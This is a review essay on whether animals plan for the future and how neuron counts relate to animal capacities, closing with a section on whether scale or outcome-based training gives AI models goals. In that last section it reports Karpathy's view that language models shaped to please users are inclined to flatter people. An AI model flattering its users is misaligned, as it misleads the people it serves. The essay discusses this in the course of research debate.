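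Lind also assumed that the animals already knew how to hold on to objects and move between rooms. The simulation therefore explains why an ape picks up the tube, but not why it keeps the tube for 14 hours and brings it back. An attachment to valuable objects might explain this too, but the simulation did not test it.

Lind's results mostly followed the trends in the real data, including a drop when the small piece of food was available, but they underestimated the ravens' success with the stone. Lind did not fit a planning model to the same data, so the simulation shows that learned association is enough to produce these choices, but not that it is the more likely explanation.

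Part of the disagreement is about the word "planning". Osvath and Kabadayi count any decision about a future beyond the animal's current senses, as long as the animal has no inborn tendency to make it. Lind points out that the simulated raven meets this definition. But the simulated raven never works out what an action will lead to, and it would fail a devaluation test, because the tube would keep its value after the food had lost its value. Lind also notes that programs built on associative learning beat people at Go and chess, but that comparison is less helpful because the Go program also searches through possible moves and the simulated raven doesn't.

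### Apes that did not behave as expected

In the last ape experiment, the animals received food for bringing the hook back and did not have to use it. Two apes that had not taken part in the earlier tests brought a correct tool back only 2 times out of 16. Mulcahy and Call took this as a sign that the apes in the earlier tests had not simply linked the tool with food. Lind's simulation predicted a higher score, and Lind attributes the difference to the unclear connection between the hook and the food. With so few animals, the result is weak evidence for either planning or learned association.

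Dufour and Sterck repeatedly rewarded chimpanzees for handing a particular object to a person, but the chimpanzees failed when they had to collect the object an hour before the exchange. Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, argue that an animal relying on association alone would have taken the object that had been rewarded most often. That is fair, but an animal that planned would have taken it too. Osvath and Persson then tried a similar task with two chimpanzees and two orangutans that were used to trading with people, and found that both species could do it. Success may depend on how familiar the apes are with trading, which neither explanation had predicted.

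Wild chimpanzees also seem to prepare. In *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* (2023), Musgrave, Koni and colleagues studied videos of chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo that fish for termites with thin, fragile plant stems. Adults arrived with the stem in 84% of cases. They brought only 19% of the sturdier sticks they use to pierce the ground, which last for weeks and often lie at the nest from earlier visits. The chimpanzees might foresee what they will find at the nest, or they might have learned over years of visits that picking a stem on the way leads to termites. Musgrave and colleagues mention an experiment that counts against detailed foresight, in which apes made fewer than two tools on average for a task that needed at least eight.

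### Matching the tool to the problem

Boeckle and colleagues designed their crow study to rule out a simple preference for a rewarded object. The team included researchers from both sides of the debate and registered its methods in advance. They taught wild-caught New Caledonian crows to use three tools: a stick to get food out of a tube, a stone to collapse a platform, and a hook to drop into a dispenser. All three tools had earned the crows food, and the right choice depended on which apparatus a crow would meet later.

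The crows first learned the order of events with the tube. A crow saw the tube with food in it for one minute, then moved to a compartment out of sight of the tube. Five minutes later it chose one item from the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball and a piece of apple. Ten minutes after that it could go back to the tube. In some trials the tube held only apple and the choice included meat, which crows prefer, so the best option was to take the meat and ignore the tube. Four of the nine crows completed the training.

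In the test, these four crows saw the platform and the dispenser in alternating trials. If they had favoured the object with the best record, they would have kept taking the stick. One crow chose the right tool in nine trials out of ten, two did so in seven, and the fourth in three. Guessing among the five items would give an average of two correct choices in ten.

The crows never took the ball or the apple, so these were poor distractors. Boeckle and colleagues therefore recalculated the odds as if there had been only three options, and three of the crows still did better than chance. A tougher comparison is a crow that has given up on the stick and guesses between the stone and the hook. It would get seven or more right about one time in six, so only the best crow's score is convincing by itself. Together, the four crows chose correctly 26 times out of 40, and such guessing would produce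 a score at least that high about 4% of the time.

These results are hard to explain with Lind's simulation, in which a tool has the same value whichever apparatus the animal saw earlier. But a slightly richer kind of association could explain them. During training, each crow learned which tool went with which apparatus. Seeing the platform might remind the crow of the stone, and it might still favour the stone five minutes later. This would require a good memory but no expectations about the future. Boeckle and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, partly because of the delays, but accept that they can't completely rule out associative learning.

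### Jays that store breakfast

Experiments with scrub-jays avoid one weakness of the spoon test, because the birds received no reward for storing food in the test compartments before the researchers measured it. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes how Raby and colleagues ran them in 2007. Over six days, each bird spent some mornings in a compartment with food and others in a compartment where no food came for the first two hours. The birds received only powdered food, which they could not store, until the sixth evening, when they got whole food and access to both compartments. According to *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, the eight birds stored an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other.

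The 2025 review *Episodic memory in animals?* describes a second experiment, in which one compartment offered peanuts in the morning and the other offered kibble. The jays preferred to store in each compartment the food it had lacked. Since they had never stored food there before, they could not have learned from past success where to put it. Lind accepts that the simulation does not cover experiments on food-storing birds.

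A simpler explanation is that jays have an inborn tendency to spread each kind of food across several places, which makes a thief that finds one store unlikely to get all the peanuts. A jay with this tendency would put food where it had seen little of that food, and so would seem to be planning for the next morning. In other experiments, jays stored a food that they would lack later even when they had just eaten their fill of it. But those experiments ran for several rounds, so the birds could have learned from the first recovery which kind of storing worked.

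Amodio and colleagues designed a schedule in which planning and spreading would lead to opposite choices. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in turn over nine days, and the food alternated daily between two kinds, X and Y.

| Compartment | Food on past visits | Food due on the next visit | A planner stores | A spreader stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (days 1, 4, 7) | X, Y, X | Y | X | Y |
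| B (days 2, 5, 8) | Y, X, Y | X | Y | X |
| C (days 3, 6, 9) | X, Y, X | Y | X | Y |

On the ninth day, six birds could store both foods in all three compartments. One stored nothing and another stored a single item. The other four mostly stored the food they preferred, with no clear difference between compartments. In an easier version, the compartments offered either food or no food. Half the birds divided their stores almost evenly, including one that put seven, eight and seven items in the three compartments. In a statistical comparison, the researchers put the probability of even storing at 72%, of spreading food to make up for past shortages at 16%, and of planning at 0.2%.

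These experiments differed somewhat from the scrub-jay study. The birds had to follow two overlapping cycles after only 15 minutes a day in a compartment, and each bird took a single test. So a jay that can learn that one room never has breakfast might well fail to work out what is due on day ten.

Still, when Martin and colleagues tested another species, the Canada jay, in 2021, they found no evidence that it plans for the future. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, a 2014 study, scrub-jays stored food as readily when they would recover it after 49 hours as after one. Perhaps they don't mind waiting, or perhaps they don't represent the delay at all. The breakfast result is some of the best evidence of planning in birds, but it comes from only eight birds, and the tendency to spread food explains it about as well as planning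 does.

### Does planning need a good memory for order?

Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, make a broader argument that, if correct, would settle the question for every species except humans. They propose that animals remember a series of events only as a collection of fading traces. On this view, if a pigeon sees a green light and then a red one, its memory of red is stronger because it is fresher, but the pigeon does not remember the order itself.

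In one experiment, zebra finches learned to respond to the sound patterns ABA and BAB, but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. The three most recent sounds explain how they then responded to longer patterns. They largely ignored ABBA, which ends in BBA, and responded more to ABAB, which ends in BAB. If they had learned a rule that the first and last sounds must match, they would have done the opposite. Apes struggle with order too. Jon-And and Lind report in *Animals can’t talk like humans do* that bonobos failed to learn the difference between yellow followed by blue and blue followed by yellow in 2,400 trials.

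In a companion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Lind and Jon-And argued that animals can't do mental simulation, because it requires keeping events in the right order, and that associative learning best explains any behaviour or brain activity that suggests otherwise. They think animals learn long series of actions one step at a time, through conditioned reinforcement. Young wild chimpanzees, for example, take nearly four years to combine the five actions needed to crack a nut with a stone.

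In *Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck*, Jacobs, Persson and Gärdenfors (2025) replied that there is overwhelming evidence of simulation in mammals and birds. They cited predictive maps, cognitive control and active sleep.

A predictive map records, for each place, how often the animal can expect to visit other places afterwards. The animal can then value a place s by adding up what those later places are worth:

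V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after s, and R(s′) is what s′ is worth now. Suppose a rat has learned that the left arm of a maze leads to grapes and the right arm to nuts. If the rat stops liking grapes, R changes and it can turn right without any new experience of the maze. But if someone moves a wall so that the left arm now leads to the nuts, M is out of date until the rat has explored the new layout. A predictive map like M is more than a set of stored values, but an animal can use one without imagining a route step by step.

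Cognitive control is the ability to override a habitual response in favour of a current goal. It would be useful to animals whether or not they plan. Active sleep is a stage of sleep in which the brain is highly active but receives little outside input. This activity could simulate events, but a sleeping animal has nothing to choose, so the activity may help it store memories or learn values rather than plan.

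The weakest step in Lind and Jon-And's argument is the inference that animals with a poor memory for order cannot simulate a sequence of future events. If a brain can use each prediction to make the next, it can produce them in the right order without having memorised the sequence. A poor memory for order would probably limit how far ahead an animal could plan, but it would not obviously prevent the animal from planning two or three steps ahead.

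The memory tests are also open to dispute. In *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025) suspect that animals fail because the sequences are arbitrary and nothing indicates that the order matters. They devised a task in which the order had a physical effect. An experimenter put a ball of paper towel and a reward into a tube, one after the other. If the towel went in first, it stopped the reward from falling through into a box. Of the 13 chimpanzees that began the study, one learned to tell this order from the other combinations, after 324 trials.

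Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) replied in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence* that the result supports their view, since people learned the task much faster. They are right that one chimpanzee doesn't challenge their view much. But when there was no physical reason for the order to matter, the children in Reindl's study also found the task hard until the age of 10 or 11. Eight-year-olds can plan, so failing such a task is weak evidence that a chimpanzee can't.

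### A rat's brain running ahead of the rat

Brain recordings could avoid some of these problems, because they may show an animal representing places it has not yet reached. A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when the rat is in a particular spot. As the rat runs, the cells fire one after another. Davies and Clayton (2024) explain in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* that the cells also fire in sequence when the rat pauses, for instance where it has to choose a path in a maze. Researchers who know each cell's spot can work out which path the sequence traces.

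Amodio and colleagues list Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) among the studies that challenge the idea that only humans plan. In that study, rats searched an open arena for food and kept returning to one spot that regularly had some. Before a rat set off for that spot, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path from where it stood towards the goal. The sequence tended to match the path the rat then took, even when it had not travelled there from that starting point before.

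This finding counts against the claim that animals can't represent order, because the cells represented places in the order the rat would reach them. The new starting points also make it unlikely that the rat's brain was only replaying an old journey. But the recording doesn't show that the rat compared several paths, or that the sequence influenced its choice. The rat may have decided where to go before the sequence occurred. To show that rats use these sequences to plan, researchers would need to find that rats whose sequences are interrupted can still follow familiar routes but can no longer find new ones.

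The result may not apply to choices outside navigation, or to other animals. Davies and Clayton note that the bird hippocampus does not seem to receive the same rich input from areas that combine the senses. Birds might have to plan in some other way, so the rat recordings can't show whether the crows and jays were planning.

### An experiment that would separate the two accounts

Boeckle and colleagues suggest removing or destroying the apparatus while the crow watches, before it chooses a tool, and Lind recommends testing animals without rewarding them. Combining the two could give a clearer answer. Researchers would train crows to use a stone with one box and a hook with another, until the crows had earned equal amounts of food with each tool. The researchers would never break a box during training. In the test, a crow would see meat in both boxes and then watch the experimenter smash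 one of them, with no tools in sight. Five minutes later, it would choose between the stone and the hook.

| How the crow chooses | What it takes |
|---|---|
| By the stored value of each tool | Either tool, equally often |
| By the last box that caught its attention | The tool for the broken box |
| By working out what each tool will achieve | The tool for the intact box |

Only each crow's first choice should count, because the crow could learn from the result. If 12 crows took the test, ten or more would choose correctly by luck only about 2% of the time. Four of the nine crows got through the training in 2020, so the researchers might have to start with about 27 to end up with 12. They would also need to check that the smashing had not frightened the crows away from anything connected with the broken box. Another group of crows could watch the experimenter replace the broken box with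 a new one full of meat. A frightened crow would still avoid the tool for that box, but a crow that was planning would have no reason to.

A crow that passed would have looked only one step ahead. To measure longer plans, researchers could teach each step separately. For example, a crow could learn that a stone releases a hook in one box and, in separate training, that a hook releases meat in another. Researchers could then test whether the crow takes the stone when both boxes are present. They could keep adding steps until each species failed, and compare the number of steps it managed with the number of neurons in its pallium.

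## Which animal capacities follow neuron number once body size and ancestry are counted

If species with more neurons were found to plan more steps ahead, the result would be ambiguous, because those species also tend to be related to one another and to have larger bodies. Researchers have tried to account for both problems when studying other capacities, such as memory and innovation. Their results give some idea of what extra neurons might do for planning.

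### Why ten species can amount to two

Suppose five monkey species pass a test, five rodent species fail it, and every monkey species has more neurons than any of the rodents. If neurons made no difference and the ten species were independent, the five with the most neurons would be the five that passed only one time in 252. But the monkeys may all have inherited the ability from one ancestor. In that case the ability changed only once, so there are really two groups to compare, and the group with more neurons would have an even chance of being the one that passed even if neurons made no difference. Monkeys and rodents also differ in many other ways, such as their eyes and hands.

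Phylogenetic regression accounts for shared ancestry by assuming that close relatives tend to fall on the same side of the line fitted to the species' scores. An ordinary regression treats each species' distance from the line as independent. If two species split 10 million years ago and their family tree goes back 100 million years, they share 90% of their history, so the expected correlation between their distances from the line is 0.9. If they still differ in both neurons and scores, that difference gets a lot of weight in the fit, because shared ancestry can't explain it.

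Relatives may resemble each other less than the tree implies, so researchers often estimate the strength of the resemblance from the data. Bryer, Koopman and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, do this with a number λ between 0 and 1:

M = λV + (1 − λ)I

V contains the correlations between species expected from the tree, I represents fully independent species, and M is the mixture of V and I used in the regression. At λ = 0.5, an expected correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.45.

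This correction does not help if the relationship between brain size and body size differs between groups. Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, gives the example of a single line relating brain size to body size across monkeys, apes and insectivores (small mammals such as shrews). The monkeys and apes with the largest brains fall below the line and the insectivores with the smallest brains fall above it, so these insectivores appear to have the larger brains for their body size. The line fits neither the insectivores nor the monkeys and apes because the two groups have different slopes. Willemet therefore argues against analysing all mammals or all birds together, and thinks that correcting for ancestry does not solve the problem.

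### The overlap with body size

*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, by Kai Caspar and colleagues, measures how closely neuron number follows body mass after allowing for ancestry. Body mass explains 78–82% of the variation in forebrain neuron number among mammals, and about 90% among primates. It explains 60% among birds as a whole, but about 88% among parrots and songbirds alone. Even humans and ravens have roughly as many neurons as expected for their body mass and group.

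This makes it hard to separate the effect of neurons from other effects of a large body, such as a longer life or an easier time handling the apparatus. A regression that includes both neuron number and body mass estimates the separate effect of neurons, b, with a variance of

Var(b) = σ² / [S(1 − R²)].

Here σ² is the scatter in scores that neither factor explains, S is the total spread in neuron number among the species, and R² is the share of that spread that body mass explains. At an R² of 0.9, the variance is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times what it would be at an R² of zero, and its square root, the standard error, is about 3.2 times as large.

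| Group | Share of neuron variation explained by body mass | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Mammals | 78–82% | 4.5–5.6 | 2.1–2.4 |
| Parrots and songbirds | 88% | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| Primates | 90% | 10 | 3.2 |

Without the overlap, an effect of neurons might be four standard errors from zero. Among primates, the same effect would be only about 1.3 standard errors from zero, and most researchers would report no significant effect. The overlap does not bias the estimate, but it makes it much less precise, so failing to find a separate effect of neurons in a study of primates is weak evidence that there isn't one.

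Researchers also disagree about whether to hold body mass constant. If a larger body needs more neurons to sense and move, those neurons may add nothing to thinking, so it makes sense to discount them. Caspar and colleagues point to the southern elephant seal, whose males are far larger than females. Male brains average 1,431 grams and female brains 899, but nobody has suggested a matching difference in intelligence. But if every forebrain neuron can contribute to thinking, holding body mass constant removes most of the differences that matter. The safest course is to analyse the data both ways and see whether the result changes.

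Jensen and colleagues view neuron counts more favourably, calling the number of neurons in the forebrain the "best available brain-based proxy" for mental performance in birds and mammals, though they also find Herculano-Houzel's view somewhat reductive. They argue that neuron number does not follow body size in any simple way, since a songbird has far more neurons than a reptile of the same mass. Caspar's team accepts the example but replies that neuron number and body size are closely linked within each group. Both points are correct, because the songbird example compares species from different groups.

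A stronger objection to calling neuron count the best proxy is that hardly any studies have tested neuron counts directly. Caspar and colleagues report that none of the 16 papers Jensen's team cited for its claim analysed neuron counts, and that most emphasised brain size relative to body size. Neuron count's correlation with body size is a weaker objection, because brain size correlates with body size too.

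### Judging which amount is larger

Bryer and colleagues combined 49 studies of 672 animals from 33 species of birds and mammals to compare how precisely different species judge quantities. Some animals chose between sets of items on a screen. Others chose between amounts of food that an experimenter showed them all at once or piece by piece.

The researchers assumed that an animal's impression of a number n varies from one look to the next with a standard deviation of wn. The figure w, called the Weber fraction, is smaller in animals with more precise judgement. If the two impressions vary independently, the chance of correctly picking the larger of two numbers depends on

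z = (n₁ − n₂) / [w√(n₁² + n₂²)].

When comparing 12 with 10, an animal with a w of 0.2 has a z of 0.64 and chooses correctly about 74% of the time. An animal with a w of 0.5 chooses correctly about 60% of the time.

Ancestry had a clear effect, as related species tended to have similar precision. Species with more densely packed neurons in the cortex or pallium were also more precise, but density had been measured in only 12 species. Brain size relative to body size had a weaker effect, and the number of neurons in the cerebellum had none. Bryer's team does not list the number of cortical neurons among the factors that had an effect.

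The evidence for cortical neuron number was poor in any case. The researchers had measured counts for only 12 species and estimated the rest, all primates, from brain mass:

neurons in the cortex = 37.8 million × (brain mass in grams)^0.891.

A neuron count estimated this way adds no information beyond brain mass. The formula gives two primates with equally heavy brains the same number of neurons, even if their true numbers differ.

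The density result is also hard to interpret. The link with density in the cortex or pallium came from primates and birds, while a similar link in the cerebellum came from other mammals and disappeared when the researchers analysed primates alone. Willemet worries about this kind of difference between groups. The researchers also tested each factor separately rather than comparing neuron density and body size in one model. And birds with more densely packed neurons innovate less, which should not happen if dense packing generally improved thinking.

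Doing well on one test also doesn't guarantee doing well on another. Coyotes did very well in MacLean's cylinder task, but they and horses had the lowest estimated precision in judging quantity among the non-primate mammals. The estimates for both species were uncertain.

### Short-term memory in 41 primates

Short-term memory is probably more relevant to planning than judging quantities is. ManyPrimates, a collaboration that pools animals from many laboratories and zoos, tested it in 421 animals from 41 species. An experimenter hid food under one of three identical cups, and the animal chose a cup either immediately or after 15 or 30 seconds. None of 11 measures of the animals' lives and senses, including group size, diet and daily travel distance, predicted performance. This counts against the idea that a species' way of life, at least as measured here, shapes its short-term memory.

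van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, reanalysed the scores and found that species with larger brains did better. Allowing for ancestry, each doubling of brain mass went with about eight more correct choices in 100. Across all 41 species the evidence for this was only just significant, but it became much stronger when the researchers kept only the 11 species with at least ten animals each. Many of the other averages came from very few animals, so individual differences could easily have hidden the pattern. Brain size relative to body size made no detectable difference. Nor did the size of the neocortex predict scores any better than the size of the whole brain.

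Van Schaik and colleagues suggest that larger-brained species may score higher because they are better at directing their attention to a task that brings food. They cite an experiment in which monkeys did much better with nine boxes than with two, apparently because they did not watch closely when the task was easy. Memory may not explain the link. If larger brains held information for longer, their advantage should have grown with the delay, but larger-brained species were already ahead when the animals could choose at once, and scores fell at about the same rate in all species.

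This study cannot separate the effect of neuron number from that of brain size. The team left out estimated neuron counts because they correlated with brain size at more than 0.98. Including both in one regression would make the variance of each estimated effect at least 25 times larger than if they were unrelated. The team also didn't include body mass alongside brain mass, so although the relationship with brain size remains after correcting for ancestry, some other advantage of large bodies could still explain it.

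### Innovation, tools and fear of new things

The study of feeding innovations in birds remains the best evidence that a capacity follows neuron number, because the link held with and without a correction for body mass. Caspar and colleagues know of no other study of mental ability that combines measured neuron numbers with a correction for ancestry.

The innovation study also helps explain why studies of brain size in birds have produced conflicting results. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates, and fossil* reports that innovation and tool use in birds correlate with brain size relative to body size, not absolute brain size. Ostriches, emus and turkeys have fairly large brains because they are large birds, but show little innovation. In primates, innovation and tool use correlate with cortex size, whether or not researchers adjust for body size.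 According to the University of Barcelona, neuron numbers link innovation in birds to both absolute and relative brain size. Birds that have gained many pallial neurons tend to have brains that are large in both senses.

*Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found almost no correlation between innovation and brain size among 144 bird species that people have introduced to new regions (r = −0.05). But the correlation did not account for ancestry or for how closely ornithologists had watched each species. Introduced species may also be an unusual sample of birds.

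Laboratory tests suggest that neuron number or brain size may matter for some kinds of flexible behaviour and not others. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild and brain* reports several tests on 203 birds from 15 species of passerines, the order that includes songbirds. Species that were better at getting food out of puzzles had larger brains and invented more feeding techniques in the wild. But brain size did not predict how well the birds learned which cue led to food, adjusted when the cues were reversed, or performed on a self-control test. The link between brain size and self-control that MacLean's team found did not appear in these birds, which is a problem for treating self-control as a stand-in for planning.

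Boldness might explain some of the link between neurons and innovation. ManyBirds, a similar collaboration for birds, measured wariness of unfamiliar objects in 1,439 birds of 136 species (Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues, 2025, *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*). The researchers timed how long each bird took to touch familiar food, with and without an unfamiliar object beside it. Species with broader diets were less wary. Each additional type of food in a species' diet shortened the delay caused by the object by about a minute, and body mass made no detectable difference.

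If species with many neurons are also less wary, some of their innovations may come from boldness rather than better thinking. The ManyBirds study included no brain measure, so it can't show whether this is true. Researchers could check by adding wariness to the innovation analysis for species that appear in both datasets. Wariness could also spoil a test of planning, because a frightened bird may fail without considering the problem.

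### More neurons within one species

Comparing members of the same species removes most of the difficulty with ancestry, and breeding animals for larger brains comes closer to an experiment. Researchers bred guppies over five generations for large or small brains relative to their bodies. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number*, then counted the neurons of 53 females. The large-brained fish had brains about 15.4% heavier than those of the small-brained fish, with 11.9% more neurons and a similar neuron density.

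Earlier tests had found that the large-brained fish were better at learning about numbers and mazes, at choosing mates and at avoiding predators. They also adapted better when researchers switched which choice was rewarded. Their eyesight was no sharper, so better vision does not explain these advantages.

Experiments that bred fish for larger brains are the strongest evidence that increasing brain size can improve what an animal does. But the breeders selected for brain mass, not neuron number, and the large-brained fish may also have had more connections or other inherited differences that helped them. None of the tests measured planning, and a fish can learn a maze by association.

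The evidence from other species is mixed. Caspar and colleagues cite a study of laboratory mice that found no link between neuron number and performance, and research on humans that suggests a moderate link. The human studies relied on indirect measures of neuron number, and their results differed markedly between men and women. Bryer and colleagues mention that the raccoons that did best on a puzzle box had more cells in the hippocampus, but the extra cells may not have been neurons.

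Negative results like the one in mice are weak evidence, because members of a species differ much less in neuron number than species do. In the primate memory test, each doubling of brain mass was associated with about eight more correct choices in 100. If doubling neuron number had the same effect in mice, a mouse with 12% more neurons than another would make only about one more correct choice in 100, a difference few studies could detect. By the same reasoning, if the guppies' advantages were large, something besides neuron number probably contributed.

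Brain size may be an especially poor guide to neuron number within a species. For *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons Across but Not Within*, Teles, Melo and colleagues (2025) raised tilapia of the same age in identical tanks that held 15, 30, 60 or 120 fish. Fish from less crowded tanks grew larger and had larger brains with more neurons. But among fish from the same tank, those with more neurons did not have larger brains. Their neurons were more densely packed, as earlier studies had found in mice and chickens. If people vary in the same way, a brain scan that measures only size would be a poor way to tell who has more neurons.

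Teles and colleagues also show that growing conditions, such as crowding, can change neuron number without selection. Researchers could therefore raise groups of genetically similar fish with different numbers of neurons and compare what they can do. Crowding might also affect learning in other ways, so the researchers would need to separate those effects from the effect of neuron number.

### What best predicts each capacity

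The table includes some results from earlier sections. The final column concerns the predictor named in the second.

| Capacity | Best predictor so far | Species compared | How firm the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control | Absolute brain volume | 36 birds and mammals; 15 passerines in a separate study | Fairly firm in monkeys and apes; absent in the passerines |
| Innovation | Number of neurons in the pallium | 99 birds | Firmest for neuron number, but from one study |
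| Tool use | Relative brain size in birds; cortex size in primates | Many birds and primates; four animals for neuron number | Firm for brain size; very weak for neuron number |
| Judging quantity | Ancestry, then neuron density in the cortex or pallium | 33 birds and mammals; 12 for density | Firm for ancestry; tentative for density |
| Short-term memory | Absolute brain size | 41 primates | Fairly firm, but not separated from body size |
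| Spatial memory | Size of the hippocampus | Ten tits and chickadees in the main comparison described earlier | Mixed; the comparison measured food storing, not memory |
| Planning for the future | Unknown | None | No direct test |

None of these studies tested neuron number against planning across many species. ManyPrimates tested short-term memory, and the first ManyBirds study tested fear of new objects. Innovation is the closest match, but it need not involve planning.

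Kverková and colleagues have compiled neuron counts for 251 species, but researchers lack a planning test that many species can take. Even with such a test, it would be hard to choose species that separate the effects of neuron number and body mass. If 20 species were enough when the two were unrelated, researchers would need about 200 primates to get an equally precise answer, but only about 50 birds. Birds separate the two factors better partly because different groups of birds have very different numbers of neurons for their size. However, neuron numbers rose in only a few lineages, so differences between those groups could also reflect ancestry.

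Carnivorans, the order that includes cats, dogs and bears, might be a better choice. Across the eight species that Jardim-Messeder and colleagues examined, body mass explains only about 46% of the variation in cortical neuron number, on logarithmic scales and without correcting for ancestry.

| | Body mass | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.5 kg | 35 g | 250 million |
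| Raccoon | 6.2 kg | 34 g | 438 million |
| Brown bear | 350 kg | 315 g | 251 million |

If the number of cortical neurons matters most, raccoons should plan further ahead than cats, and bears should do no better than cats. If brain size matters most, bears should do much better than cats and raccoons, which should be about level. If a varied diet matters most, raccoons and bears should both do better than cats, which eat a much narrower range of foods. These three species could not settle the question because they also differ in other ways. Lions and dogs would be a useful addition because they have similar numbers of cortical neurons, though the lion studied was about nine times as heavy. Researchers would first need to count neurons in more animals, because the current figures come from one cat, one bear, one lion, two dogs and two raccoons.

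## Three views on whether scale alone makes AI agentic

If researchers tested cats, raccoons and bears and found that the animals with the most cortical neurons planned furthest ahead, some people might conclude that a language model that keeps growing should eventually begin to pursue goals. Others think goals come from a particular kind of training, whatever the size of the model. Still others suspect that more capable systems pursue goals less consistently than simple ones.

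### Scale brings agency

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made a well-known case for scale in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020. OpenAI had just announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, yet it could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic after seeing a few examples. Gwern concluded that intelligence probably needs only simple units and simple learning rules, applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. Gwern also argued that powerful networks are scaled-up weak ones, much as human brains look like "scaled-up primate brains", a phrase Herculano-Houzel also uses.

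The link from predicting text to having goals depends on the order in which a model learns. It learns the easiest patterns first, such as which letters are common, then which words exist and which appear together. Each later pattern improves its predictions by less. Gwern's example is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that guesses between "he" and "she" loses one bit, the information in a coin toss. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character, while learning how common each letter is saves about 3 bits per character.

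Tracking what people want is one of the later things a language model learns. Gwern imagines a scene in which a dozen dinner guests scheme for power as they talk. To predict who will flatter whom, a model has to keep track of what each guest wants. It will learn to do so only if it is large enough, and has enough training text, to have already learned the easier patterns.

Gwern argues in an appendix that a sufficiently accurate simulation of an agent is an agent. The example is SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to work out its steps. When someone asks it for a can of Coke, it often finds one, picks it up and brings it back. Gwern thinks a model could fail to learn how to pursue a goal from all the plans in human writing only if it were too small or had too little data.

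Gwern once doubted that scale would be enough to make a language model intelligent. A perfect predictor of text might have to be intelligent, but nobody could know beforehand that training would get close to one. That might take more text than exists, or the model might keep storing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 largely removed these doubts for Gwern. But they were about ability, and translating a sentence well isn't evidence that a model has goals.

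In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends part of this position against Sutton, a computer scientist. Patel argues that a model can't predict trillions of words of internet text without a good model of the world, and that this gives it a head start when it later learns from experience. His position is more modest than Gwern's, since he expects experience to supply much of what comes next. In a follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. But a learner whose episodes last one token never gains by accepting a worse result now for a better one later, so its training doesn't directly reward looking ahead.

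### Agency comes from training on outcomes

Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning and regards having a goal as the essence of intelligence. In the interview, he says that predicting the next token isn't a goal, because the prediction doesn't change anything in the world. He also doubts that language models have a model of the world, because they predict what a person would say, not what will happen. Similarly, someone who had read thousands of cake recipes could write another plausible one without finding out whether the cake would rise.

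Patel objected that a model will predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton answered that the real reply would not surprise the model, meaning the model would not change its later predictions because of it. That is a real limitation, but the model still makes predictions even if it never corrects them.

Sutton allows one exception, mathematics, where developers can give a system the goal of finding a proof. He thinks the physical world is different because a system has to learn the consequences of its actions there, whereas the rules of mathematics are already known. But developers can take a model that has only predicted text and train it to write proofs that a computer checks. If the resulting model has a goal, learning from text first did not prevent it from acquiring one. Sutton's objection then applies to pretraining as a source of goals, and much less to language models in general.

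Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, instead want agents to learn from long streams of experience. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking system. A language tutor, similarly, might work with one student for years. Its reward would come from the student's exam results rather than an expert's opinion of its lessons, so it could discover good methods that experts underrate. It could also learn to predict how the student would respond and use those predictions to plan, perhaps giving a lesson that set the student back for a while but helped in the end.

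Silver and Sutton also think scale matters. They report that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, kept improving with a larger network, more games and more time to compute each move. But AlphaZero's training rewarded winning from the start, so the extra scale made it better at pursuing a goal it already had. Some AI developers have moved in the direction Silver and Sutton recommend. Hsu (2025) quotes a review of 2025 that attributes most of the year's progress in capability to much longer reinforcement learning on models of similar size.

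The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks Sutton is wrong about how animals learn. *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) gives the example of a newborn zebra that can soon run after its mother. It has had no time to learn this by trial and error, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. Karpathy calls language models ghosts because they begin as imitations of documents people have written.

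Karpathy's *The space of minds* explains the difference between animals and language models by what shaped them. Animals had to keep their bodies working, survive in a dangerous world, and compete for status and mates. Language models were shaped first to imitate text, then to score well on tasks, and then to please users. Karpathy therefore expects a model to be good at guessing what task it faces and inclined to flatter people. He lists self-preservation only among the drives of animals. Although Karpathy and Sutton disagree about animals, both think a system's goals come from the results that shaped it.

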